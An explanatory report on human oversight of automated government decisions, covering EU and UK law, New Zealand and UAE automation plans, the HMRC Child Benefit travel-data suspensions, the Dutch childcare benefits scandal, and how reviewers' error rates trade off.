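# Human oversight of automated government decisions: why errors that spread between systems are hard to detect and correct

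## Automated decisions in government and the people who supervise them

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make a public decision about a person, or to supply the result that an official then adopts. Governments use it to decide who qualifies for a benefit, how much tax someone owes, how many hours of home care a disabled person receives and whom to investigate for fraud. Some of this software uses artificial intelligence and some only does arithmetic. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the EU's own privacy regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), counts both as automated decision-making. The broad definition makes sense because a badly written formula can stop a payment just as a bad prediction can.

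Agencies that automate decisions usually promise that a person will supervise the software. This person, the operator, may be a caseworker, an assessor or a compliance officer. How useful this supervision is depends on details such as when the operator first sees a case and what they are allowed to change.

### A benefit claim from application to payment

Carol Dunn is an invented claimant in an invented country. She cooks in a school kitchen and applies for a rent supplement of up to 90 dollars a week. The supplement falls by 25 cents for every dollar she earns above 400 dollars a week.

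Dunn fills in an online form. Software checks that she has answered every question and that her identity number appears in the population register. No official sees this step. The software then fetches her earnings from the tax office, where her employer has reported 1,840 dollars for the past four weeks, or 460 a week. Dunn also declared 460 a week, so the claim proceeds. Comparing two agencies' records on the same person and acting on any difference is called data matching.

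Next, a fraud model gives the claim a score between 0 and 100. Dunn has moved house twice in a year, and in the old investigations that the developers used to build the model, frequent movers had more often made false claims. Her claim scores 74, above the agency's threshold of 70, so the software holds it and sends it to a caseworker with the advice to refuse it unless Dunn can prove her tenancy. The caseworker rings her, reads the lease and releases the claim. This is an override, in which an operator replaces the system's result in a single case. The model had produced a wrongful flag, meaning it marked as suspect someone who was entitled to the money.

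The software now works out the amount. Dunn earns 60 dollars above the limit, so it subtracts a quarter of that, 15 dollars, from 90, which leaves 75 dollars a week. The caseworker clicks "approve" and the payment goes out overnight. Six months later the software sends Dunn a form asking whether her circumstances have changed. If she does not answer in time, it suspends her payments without anyone at the agency having to open her file.

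The income formula is rule-based. People wrote the conditions, the computer applies them, and anyone with the rule and the figures can redo the calculation by hand. The fraud model is machine-learned. A training procedure used thousands of past cases to work out how much weight to give each fact about a claimant. Nobody wrote a rule about moving house, and no caseworker could reproduce the score of 74 by hand. An operator therefore has to look for different problems in each system. If the formula gives a wrong answer, either the rule departs from the statute or an input figure was wrong. A fraud score is an estimate, and it will be wrong about some people even when the model works as its developers intended. To know how often, the agency has to measure the error rate, which is the share of results that are wrong.

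The advice to refuse Dunn's claim was a recommendation, since a caseworker had to act on it, whereas the suspension after six months is a decision. The EDPS argues that this distinction is clear on paper but blurs in practice. If an operator accepts a result mainly because a machine produced it (a habit that psychologists call automation bias), the process is effectively automated, and the EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for it. Its example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. This is weak evidence of deference, since the officers may have reached the same view unaided. Still, the EDPS recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's advice, the agency should treat the system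 as if it decided alone.

Three phrases describe the operator's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as Dunn's caseworker did. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene, such as a team leader who watches the daily number of suspensions and can halt them. With the human outside the loop, nobody watches the system as it runs, as with the identity check. A single claim can pass through all three arrangements in one afternoon, so an agency's statement that it keeps a human in the loop means little unless the agency specifies the step.

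### Supervision as four steps

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Dividing this work more finely helps show where oversight breaks down. Someone has to notice a fault, find its cause, decide what to do about it and make the change.

Suppose Dunn's employer sends the tax office a payroll file that counts holiday pay twice. Her earnings appear as 520 dollars a week instead of 460, and her supplement falls from 75 dollars to 60. To notice the error, a caseworker has to doubt a believable figure from an official source. To find the cause, someone has to inspect the payroll file, which another agency holds. The benefits agency can then make a case-level correction, which fixes one person's decision, by repaying Dunn her 15 dollars a week. Or it can stop relying on the file for everyone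 whose pay it contains. That would be a rule-level correction, a change to the rule, data feed or model that produced the wrong decisions. Someone then has to carry out the correction. A caseworker may be allowed to enter the right figure but find the next morning that the nightly update has restored 520.

Each of these steps can fail while the others succeed. An attentive caseworker may catch the wrong figure but never learn where it came from. A technician at the tax office may know where the duplicate arises but have no authority over benefit payments. Managers may agree on a repair and then wait months for a contractor to program it. Operators are commonly trained to be more sceptical, but this helps mainly with the first step.

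### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. One of the exceptions matters a great deal to governments because it allows a law to authorise such decisions, provided that the law includes safeguards.

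Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on the meaning of "solely". *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local councils, explains that European data protection authorities consider a decision outside Article 22 only if a person's involvement is more than a token gesture and that person has the authority and competence to change the result. The report also describes a recent Austrian ruling in which the court looked at working practice. Features that counted against calling a system "solely" automated included training advisers to make independent assessments, routine scrutiny of results, record keeping and discussion of the outcome with the person concerned.

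The EU's AI Act also requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (*Article 14*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). These include systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it (European Commission). They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and halt the system with a stop button or something similar (activeMind.legal). *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts the duty to counter over-reliance mainly on developers and so does too little about causes in design and the workplace.

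None of this binds benefit agencies yet. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the class that includes benefit decisions, on the ground that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. Systems already in use by that date come under the Act only once their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that starts using a new eligibility model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

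Britain used to restrict automated decisions but now permits most of them with safeguards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. An agency may take such decisions if it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so many disability benefits are still subject to rules much like the old ones.

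Shoosmiths points out that, as a side effect, the new rule removes an agency's reason to involve a person before a decision is made for most data. Under the old rule, doing so kept the system outside the prohibition. Agencies can now leave human review until after the decision, when only people who complain will get it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, tries to define "meaningful" human involvement in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance of 31 March 2026 on automated decision-making (ADM). The ICO wants a trained reviewer with the discretion to change the result to consider the relevant facts in each case before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the unchecked decisions. Human involvement in designing the system does not count either. Under the draft, however, software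 that merely applies a rule a human has already set may not be making a "decision". The ICO's example is a shop's system that accepts some payment cards and rejects others, while its benefits example involves profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The draft leaves it unclear whether a plain income formula like the one that determined Dunn's supplement counts as a decision.

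Most of these duties apply to one decision at a time. A British claimant who contests a decision gets a review of that decision. Article 14 mentions addressing anomalies, but the specific powers it lists are to set aside an output and to stop the whole system. Neither provision by itself requires anyone to recheck other cases affected by the same fault. The AI Act comes closer to requiring this in a separate rule that developers monitor their systems after sale.

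### How 41 policies describe the human role

Legislators elsewhere have relied on the same safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about American tools that score the risk of reoffending or of harm to a child. It sorts them by the principle each emphasises.

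Twenty of the 41 policies are laws or bills that restrict decisions made "solely" by software or attach protections to them. The GDPR served as the model, and versions of its rule have appeared in Kenya, Brazil, Bahrain and South Africa. Twelve of the laws expressly let a person demand that a human review the decision afterwards. Green argues that the restriction did not apply to most of the public algorithms that have caused an outcry, because they already had an official at the end of the process. He also argues that, as these laws are written, an agency can avoid the restriction by giving an official a nominal role.

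Fourteen documents stress human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decision-making requires a human to make the final decision when the impact on people is high. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses a model to score reports of child neglect, defends the model by saying supervisors have "full discretion" over which reports to pursue. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them.

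The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. A Washington State law, for example, requires meaningful human review when agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions. None of the seven defines the word precisely, but Green finds three recurring elements: the reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information without depending on the output. The ICO's 2026 draft sets out much the same criteria and adds firmer tests of timing and coverage.

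The numbers describe only the documents Green found by searching for recent legislation and following academic and press coverage. Ten of the fourteen that stress discretion concern American tools that Green chose because they were controversial. The more durable finding is that the documents seldom cite evidence that officials can oversee these tools effectively. Green reads the research as showing that they mostly cannot, and would therefore require agencies to justify a system publicly before adopting it. Green also argues that promising human oversight is itself harmful because it makes faulty tools look acceptable.

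### New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates in 2026

On 29 May 2026, New Zealand's Parliament passed a bill that widens automation in government by letting the Ministry of Social Development use software to make benefit decisions, as 1News reported in *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). The government used urgency, a procedure that skips the committee stage at which the public can comment, according to Crimp's *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*. The bill received assent on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's page on it (2026).

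New Zealand's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* repeals the short list of matters to which earlier law confined automation. Under the bill, the ministry may approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under the provisions that the law covers. The bill defines an automated decision as one without "substantial human involvement". The ministry must keep a standard for such systems that covers accuracy, bias, human oversight and four other topics, and it must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission before approving that standard.

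The ministry plans to use automation more narrowly than the power allows. It told reporters that it would not use generative AI such as ChatGPT. *Modernising our processes*, a page by Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, refers to rules-based decisions and argues for automating them because staff make millions of decisions a year, many of them simple, and manual work causes delays for people who need money. The Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement on the bill (2026) explains how staff and software would divide the yearly review of a benefit. If a recipient confirms that the ministry's information is correct, software continues the payment, except in certain cases that staff must look at first, such as three years in a row without a declared change. If the recipient reports a change, a staff member assesses it. If the recipient does not reply by the deadline,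 software suspends the benefit.

Software of this kind is already running. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) announced that from 1 July software would continue or suspend two benefits for people who care for children whose parents have died or cannot look after them. The ministry has to give at least 20 working days' notice where practicable, which is a real protection, but a human gets involved before the money stops only if the carer replies. Software that detects only a missing reply cannot distinguish a carer who no longer needs the benefit from one who never saw the letter.

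According to the ministry's statement, the Privacy Commissioner's office supported the added safeguards but remained concerned about such a general power. In *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, a statement for the opposition Green Party, Menéndez March (2026) predicted that people would lose support they are legally entitled to. Under the ministry's standard, staff who cannot remove or sufficiently reduce a system's unintended bias must add substantial human involvement, and the decision then no longer counts as automated. This bears directly on Green's argument about faulty tools, because the standard relies on a person to make up for a flaw that remains in the software.

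The United Arab Emirates plans to go much further. In April 2026 its Cabinet announced that it would move half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, whereas an ordinary model returns a single score or answer. The announcement refers to "autonomous execution and decision-making". It promises training for all federal employees and a phased introduction with continuous assessment, but it does not specify which decisions a person must approve or who may stop an agent. The government will judge ministers and directors general partly by how fast they put the new standards in place. By 12 May the country's prime minister was reviewing progress, according to a second notice from the Dubai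 Media Office.

Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, call the plan reckless. They fear that because agents act in sequence, each step building on the last, nobody will be able to reconstruct the cause of a harm by the time it becomes visible. This is a forecast, and two years is too short to produce a record that would settle it. But a less publicized decision from the same Cabinet meeting lends their concern some support. Ministers approved a policy of collecting data once and sharing it among federal bodies, local bodies and private companies. Residents will have fewer forms to fill in, but many separate systems will act on the same data about them, including data that is wrong.

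## How one wrong record becomes many wrong decisions

When several agencies use the same data about a person, a mistake in that data can affect many decisions. A cascade is a chain in which one system's wrong output becomes another system's input. Each agency may apply its own rules correctly, so a check inside any one of them can find nothing wrong.

### From a payroll file to a debt

The double-counted holiday pay in Carol Dunn's payroll file could lead to a series of wrong decisions. The tax office now has her earning 520 dollars a week instead of 460. It collects this figure to deduct income tax, and for that purpose the mistake does little harm, because the office will refund the extra tax once her employer's annual return shows her true pay.

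The benefits agency uses the same figure to check whether Dunn told the truth about her earnings. Its software compares 520 with the 460 she declared and treats the difference as income she concealed, although the mismatch shows only that one of the figures is wrong. The software then cuts her supplement by 15 dollars a week. Because the payroll file covers four weeks for which the agency has already paid her, it also claims back 15 dollars for each of those weeks and records a 60-dollar overpayment with the reason "undeclared earnings".

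Dunn now has a second wrong record, worse than the first. Suppose the city's housing office asks the benefits agency about applicants' debts before offering them a flat. The housing official sees an overpayment and a reason for it, both from a government source, and no mention of a payroll file. To find the mistake, the official would have to question the benefits agency, which would have to question the tax office, which would have to question the employer. The benefits agency's fraud model may also count the overpayment against Dunn the next time she claims.

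For an error to spread this way, someone must treat a record as proof of something it does not show. Australia's Robodebt scheme did this when it divided people's yearly income evenly across fortnights and treated the average as their actual pay. Agencies do this for understandable reasons, because the record already exists and is usually right, and asking every claimant for new evidence is slow and expensive.

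### Ten systems that are each wrong about 2 per cent of people

People often say that errors in automated government "compound", but they can mean different things. Errors may accumulate across many systems, one error may repeat wherever agencies copy it, or a decision may generate data that later seems to justify it.

Errors accumulate as more systems make decisions about the same people. Suppose ten systems each make a decision about everyone in a town of 10,000, and each is wrong about 2 per cent of people. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake in one system makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all ten get a given person right is 0.98^10, or about 81.7 per cent. The other 18.3 per cent, about 1,830 people, experience at least one error, even though every agency can truthfully report that it is right 98 per cent of the time. Most of those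 1,830 people experience only one error.

If all ten systems copy a single register that is wrong about 2 per cent of people, they repeat the same errors. Only 200 people are affected, but the error affects each of them ten times, once in each system.

| In a town of 10,000 people | Ten independent systems | Ten systems copying one register |
|---|---|---|
| People who meet at least one error | about 1,830 | 200 |
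| Errors per affected person | 1.1 on average | 10 |
| Average errors per resident | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| People about whom two given systems are both wrong | 4 | 200 |

A government that published only its average error rate would report the same number for both towns, even though the errors would affect their residents very differently. Someone who wrongly loses one payment can often get by on the others while they appeal, but losing a rent supplement, a tax refund and a place on the housing list in the same month leaves a person with nothing to fall back on and several appeals to write.

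Copying also undermines the most natural check for a caseworker who doubts a result, which is to look at a second system. If the two systems are independent and each is wrong about 2% of people, both will be wrong about only four people in 10,000 (0.02 × 0.02), so their agreement is strong evidence. If the second system copied its data from the first, both will be wrong about 200 people in 10,000, fifty times as many. The caseworker then learns nothing from the second system but feels more certain, and can't tell which situation applies unless the screen shows where each figure came from.

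Real agencies fall between these extremes, since they share some data and collect some of their own. One advantage of sharing is that a single correction to a common register could put right all ten decisions about a person, provided that somebody can get the register corrected. In October 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, introduced a border watch-list system called Helios that draws on other bodies' records. The ICO reported in *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* that border staff could not amend a wrong record and at first had no dedicated way to report one. By March 2026 staff had raised more than 6,500 incidents through a temporary reporting system, leading to the removal of about 5,000 incorrect records.

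### When a decision produces its own evidence

Feedback can occur within a single system. The usual example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and police patrol those areas.

In a hypothetical city, two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. The police have 20 patrols, and each records five offences a week wherever it works. For historical reasons, 12 patrols work in North and 8 in South, so the police record 60 offences in North and 40 in South. If the software distributes patrols in proportion to recorded crime, it sends 12 to North and 8 to South again, and the imbalance persists. If it instead sends 16 patrols to whichever district has the higher count, the police record 80 offences in North and 20 in South the next week. A police chief who compares the software's forecast with these records will find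 that it was accurate, because the number of patrols in each district determined how many offences were recorded there.

The loop is stronger for offences that officers mostly find by looking, such as drug possession, than for crimes that victims report, such as burglary, because victims call whether or not a patrol is nearby. The forecast may still be right, since North might really have more crime, but the police can no longer find this out from their own records. A police force could test for the loop by sending a few patrols to places chosen at random.

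Benefit fraud models can pick up the same distortion. O'Sullivan (2026) argues in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that agencies usually train such models on old enforcement data, in which poor people and minorities are over-represented because officials have watched them more closely. The essay does not measure the strength of this effect, but the mechanism is sound. The model that flagged Dunn had learned from past investigations to treat frequent house moves as a sign of fraud. If investigators used to single out frequent movers, they would have caught more cheats among them even if movers cheat no more than anyone else. A model that treats all uninvestigated claimants as honest would then learn to flag movers, and the investigations it prompts would reinforce the pattern.

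### Britain's Child Benefit and the missing journeys home

In autumn 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped paying Child Benefit to thousands of families because travel records wrongly suggested that they had left the country. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error in Child Benefit payments* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

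HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child in 2026–27, and with some exceptions only UK residents qualify. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so a family that emigrates without telling HMRC can keep collecting the money for years. HMRC estimated that fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2 per cent of spending on the benefit, and unreported moves abroad were among the most common causes.

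The Home Office had passenger data that might help, but airlines send it before departure, so it includes people who then missed the plane or cancelled. Britain does not currently collect border control data when people leave, and its data on arrivals was not available on the systems the Home Office uses for sharing. The Home Office advised HMRC that the travel data could be a starting point for enquiries but could not by itself determine where someone lived.

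HMRC checked for this in its pilot, which ran from March to December 2024. It sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 who appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. Experienced compliance staff then looked these people up in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax. HMRC dropped the cases of 527 people who seemed to have kept working in Britain during or after the supposed absence, and continued their payments. The check could not help the self-employed, who are not in PAYE, but it was valuable because its information came from employers rather than airlines, so a cancelled flight could not make it wrong.

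After a few other exclusions, HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants, suspended their payments at once and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain. It judged 61 per cent of them ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit checks. The other 39 per cent, or 1,411 people, were entitled to the money. Before the wider rollout, HMRC had assessed that the exercise would catch less than 1 per cent of eligible Child Benefit recipients. The pilot supports that assessment, since those 1,411 people were only 0.7 per cent of the sample. But an error that affects very few claimants overall can still account for a large share of the cases investigated, because claimants who have secretly emigrated are also rare.

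For the national rollout in August 2025, HMRC planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Checking payroll records takes judgement (an occupational pension can resemble a wage, for instance), and HMRC considered the check too complicated for beginners. At a workshop in May 2025, operations, analysis and policy staff had moved the check from the start of the process to the end. Nobody formally assessed the risk. For trips to most European countries, the staff at the workshop also replaced the opening letter with a 14-page one containing more than 70 questions.

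The Home Office also searched, by mistake, for absences over the previous five years instead of the 12 months covered in the pilot. The share of claimants who matched stayed about the same, so HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had begun.

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August and more than 5,000 in the week of 20 October. In all, it suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. A member of staff made each suspension by hand with the help of guidance, and HMRC told the auditors that this meant it had not used automated decision-making. But with the payroll check gone, the remaining early checks covered matters such as whether the claimant had died or was already under investigation. None of them could show whether a traveller had come home, so staff had to rely almost entirely on the match itself.

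The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes one person who got such a letter, a Belfast mother it calls Maria (not her real name). She flew to Italy for a short break and returned through Dublin, as many people in Northern Ireland do because flights there are cheaper. No one checks UK passports at the land border, so HMRC's letter said that she had left on 19 May 2025 and that it had "no record of your return". She had to supply three months of bank statements, a letter from her child's school and hospital records. Simon Pilbrow, who lives near London, got a similar letter about a five-day holiday in Vienna in 2023, although his family had flown both ways through Heathrow. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child Benefit* reports that Sharna Vincent's family had booked a trip to Portugal in October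 2023 but never went because of a serious illness. The pilot's 12-month window would have excluded both 2023 trips.

In Northern Ireland the travel data was wrong in a predictable way. A Belfast family that flies home through Dublin will seem to have emigrated after each holiday, and rechecking the same data will not reveal the mistake. HMRC's chief executive told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that 744 of the 826 people under enquiry there (90 per cent) had been eligible (Marks, 2026).

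By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants in the first rollout as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible. (The watchdog's press notice, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud and error*, refers to "over 8000" eligible claimants whose payments HMRC suspended, but this appears to leave out the 5,327 whom a later payroll check cleared.) The ineligible count is probably somewhat too high because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply to its letter, so a resident who did not reply could be counted as a confirmed overpayment. The count fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as claimants asked HMRC to reconsider.

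HMRC recognised around mid-October that something was wrong, as more claimants called and newspapers and MPs took up their stories. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. It trained the new staff to do a simplified payroll check after all, and by mid-November this had restored 5,327 payments without the claimants having to prove anything. Other claimants could confirm by telephone that they lived in Britain. HMRC apologised and backdated the payments. By the end of December it had cleared 93 per cent of the eligible claimants, though it could not calculate the average time people had gone without the money. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

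HMRC has a reasonable case for continuing. The first rollout found thousands of people who were not entitled to the benefit, and HMRC estimates the gross savings at £60 million. It considered asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility periodically instead, but that would have placed a small burden on millions of people rather than a heavy one on thousands. The National Audit Office agrees that HMRC should keep trying such methods and blames the failure on how it managed the change from pilot to rollout. The financial argument has since weakened somewhat. HMRC originally expected to save about £350 million over five years, but Marks now expects less, and the cost of the repairs has not yet been included.

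When the exercise resumed in March 2026, HMRC capped it at 50 new enquiries a week, rising to 100 in late April. A separate team checked the handling of every case. Claimants now get at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, HMRC again checks payroll records first, and the Home Office's matching includes ferries and the Channel Tunnel. People from Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland are exempt. By late July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650, of which nearly half were ineligible claims. Too few cases have closed to judge the new process, particularly as easy cases tend to close first. HMRC also wants to search for absences over a longer period to recover some of the lost savings. It promises safeguards, such as excluding absences from before the person began receiving the benefit, but families would still have to explain more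 old, half-forgotten journeys.

In October 2026 another British agency, the Department for Work and Pensions, began a similar scheme that requires banks to flag accounts whose owners may have too much in savings or may have stayed abroad too long. According to the department's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, a flag does not indicate wrongdoing, and nobody may decide a claim on the bank data alone. The Home Office gave HMRC much the same warning about travel data. To heed these warnings, staff need a second, independent source and need to know how to interpret it.

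### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Most of the British families got their payments back within a few months, but Dutch parents whom the tax authority suspected of childcare benefit fraud faced the consequences for years. A small paperwork error could lead to a large debt and then to an official label of bad faith, and each made the next harder to escape.

The benefit dates from 2005. Parents estimated their income for the coming year and received an advance, which the tax authority later checked and settled. Many estimates were bound to be wrong, and van Nispen (2024), who chaired a parliamentary inquiry into Dutch anti-fraud policy, observed that the law left the financial risk with the parents. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had recommended a hardship clause to let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing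 that with so many payments to make, the authority had to work like a machine and exceptions would be sand in the gears. This account comes from *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) ("Unprecedented injustice"), the report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

Families could come under suspicion in more than one way. The authority used software to score the risk of fraud, and O'Sullivan writes that dual nationality and low income raised a person's score. The parliamentary committee did not investigate the scoring, but it lists risk profiles that included nationality, along with blacklists, among the elements of the harsh approach. The authority also acted against parents in groups. From 2013 special teams pursued "facilitators", businesses such as childminding agencies that they suspected of helping people cheat. The authority wrongly inferred that a parent who used a suspect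 agency was probably a suspect too, and it knowingly risked harming honest parents, who then had no means of clearing themselves.

The next step was to recover the money. Under what the Dutch call the all-or-nothing approach, a parent could lose the right to the benefit for a long period over a minor shortcoming. For example, a mother who received 9,000 euros in a year and could not document 300 euros of her childcare costs would owe the full 9,000. A proportionate rule might have taken back a few hundred. Van Nispen blames parliament and government for leaving a crucial article of the law open to interpretation. The Tweede Kamer committee found that the administrative courts upheld the harsh all-or-nothing reading for years, although the statute did not compel it.

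A parent who could not pay such a sum would normally ask for instalments. But the authority could mark a debt as the result of "intent or gross negligence", which barred the parent from a payment plan. The mark was supposed to reflect a judgement about the parent's conduct. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021) records a July 2021 debate in which a member of parliament cited a new report as finding that officials had applied the mark on their own initiative to clear backlogs of work. If that is right, some parents were officially found to have acted in bad faith mainly because the authority was behind on its work. Anyone who later handled the debt would have seen the mark and had little reason to doubt it.

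By this stage the family owed thousands or even tens of thousands of euros at once, though the original fault might have been a missing receipt. The demands pushed families into poverty and strained their relationships. It is harder to establish whether they also led the authorities to take children into care.

O'Sullivan presents the scandal as the work of a statistical model built to recover as much money as possible. The parliamentary committee's findings suggest a wider explanation. The committee faults cabinet and parliament for a rigid law, the finance ministry for running the scheme as a mass process, and the courts for failing to protect individuals. A biased risk score can determine which families an agency investigates, which is a serious wrong. But even with a fair score, some parents would have had to repay the full amount over trivial mistakes. If the authority had reclaimed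 only the disputed amount and offered instalments, a wrongful flag would have caused much less damage. Most of the severity therefore came from these later steps, which an operator who only reviewed flags could not have controlled.

The Venice Commission (2021), a body of constitutional experts, gave an opinion at the Dutch parliament's request. It called the failings "serious and systemic" and found that they involved all branches of government, but concluded that the country's safeguards had eventually worked. The highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing approach on 23 October 2019, about 14 years after the benefit began.

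## Why reviewers miss wrong results and overturn right ones

An operator reviewing a case has to judge whether the system got it right, usually without being able to look up the answer. Most results are right, and the few wrong ones look the same on the screen. Psychologists study such tasks with signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators who had to tell aircraft from noise.

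The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong results from right ones, from their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they object. Asking claimants for payslips raises a caseworker's sensitivity, because a payslip can show that the 520 dollars in Carol Dunn's file should be 460. If a manager only tells the caseworker to be more suspicious, the criterion falls, and the caseworker will reject more correct figures as well as more wrong ones.

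Studies of AI tools often miss this difference because they measure only accuracy and how often people agree with the machine. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes two imaginary forensic analysts who use different tools to find suspects among thousands of files. Their outcomes look identical, but the tools lead them to demand different amounts of evidence. In a benefits office, caseworkers who needed less evidence to refuse a claim would turn away more people who are entitled to the money, while those who needed more would pay more people who are not.

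### How review can add errors

A reviewer who overturns a right result creates an error that the software did not make. Let e be the system's error rate, h the share of wrong results the reviewer catches and f the share of right results the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f

The left side is the rate at which the reviewer removes errors and the right side is the rate at which the reviewer adds them. (This assumes that the reviewer replaces every wrong result they catch with a right one.)

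Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 300 of them wrong. A reviewer then catches 60 per cent of the wrong results and overturns 5 per cent of the right ones. This corrects 180 errors but introduces 485 new ones, so the total rises from 300 to 605, even though the reviewer judges most results of both kinds correctly. At the same catch rate, review would reduce errors only if the reviewer overturned less than about 1.9 per cent of the right results.

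The reviewer could object less readily. The table changes only the criterion and holds sensitivity constant, using the bell-shaped curves from the standard version of the theory.

| How readily the reviewer objects | Wrong results caught (of 300) | Right results overturned (of 9,700) | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readily | 180 | 485 | 605 |
| Reluctantly | 100 | 97 | 297 |
| Very reluctantly | 57 | 27 | 270 |
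| Never | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The lowest total this reviewer can reach is about 270. To reach it, they must object to only 84 cases in 10,000, which removes only a tenth of the errors. An auditor who looked only at the override rate could hardly tell this reviewer from one who clicks "approve" without reading. To do much better, the reviewer needs better evidence about each case.

Review works far better on a less accurate system. If 20 per cent of 10,000 results are wrong, the reviewer who objects readily fixes 1,200 errors and adds 400, so the total falls from 2,000 to 1,200. This reviewer fixes more errors than they add only when more than about 7.7 per cent of the results are wrong. The benefit of review therefore depends on which cases an agency gives its reviewers. In HMRC's Child Benefit pilot, 39 per cent of the suspensions affected people who were entitled to the money, so reviewing the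 suspensions would have been much more productive than reviewing every award.

The formula also gives every error equal weight, which an agency may reasonably reject. Wrongly refusing a family its rent money can do more harm than wrongly paying someone for a month. In the example with 605 errors, review would still be worthwhile if each error it fixed did more than 2.7 times as much harm as each error it introduced (485 divided by 180). An agency that relies on this argument should state the weights it uses.

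Researchers who study oversight have begun to define success in a similar way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes error detection from the more demanding goal of synergy. In error detection, a person spots bad output and decides whether to override it. Synergy requires the person to intervene on wrong results and trust right ones well enough that person and machine together outperform either alone. A training course that tests officials only on planted mistakes measures how often they catch wrong results (h) but not how often they overturn right ones (f).

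Calculating both numbers also requires knowing the right answer, which is easy for Dunn's wages but hard for many other decisions. In hiring, for example, a developer and an employer may disagree about what counts as fair. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that such disputes make it difficult to establish whether a machine unduly influenced a reviewer, and concludes that expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove it.

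### Deference, aversion and selective agreement

Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people disregard a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes. Experiments have often found both, and both make decisions worse.

One reason for the mixed findings may be the type of task. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that research on automation bias has mostly dealt with cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control, where a careful person could in principle find the right answer. Research on aversion has mostly dealt with forecasts, such as whether a defendant will return to court. Government work includes both kinds of task. A caseworker might accept Dunn's official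 earnings of 520 dollars too easily but dispute her fraud score of 74.

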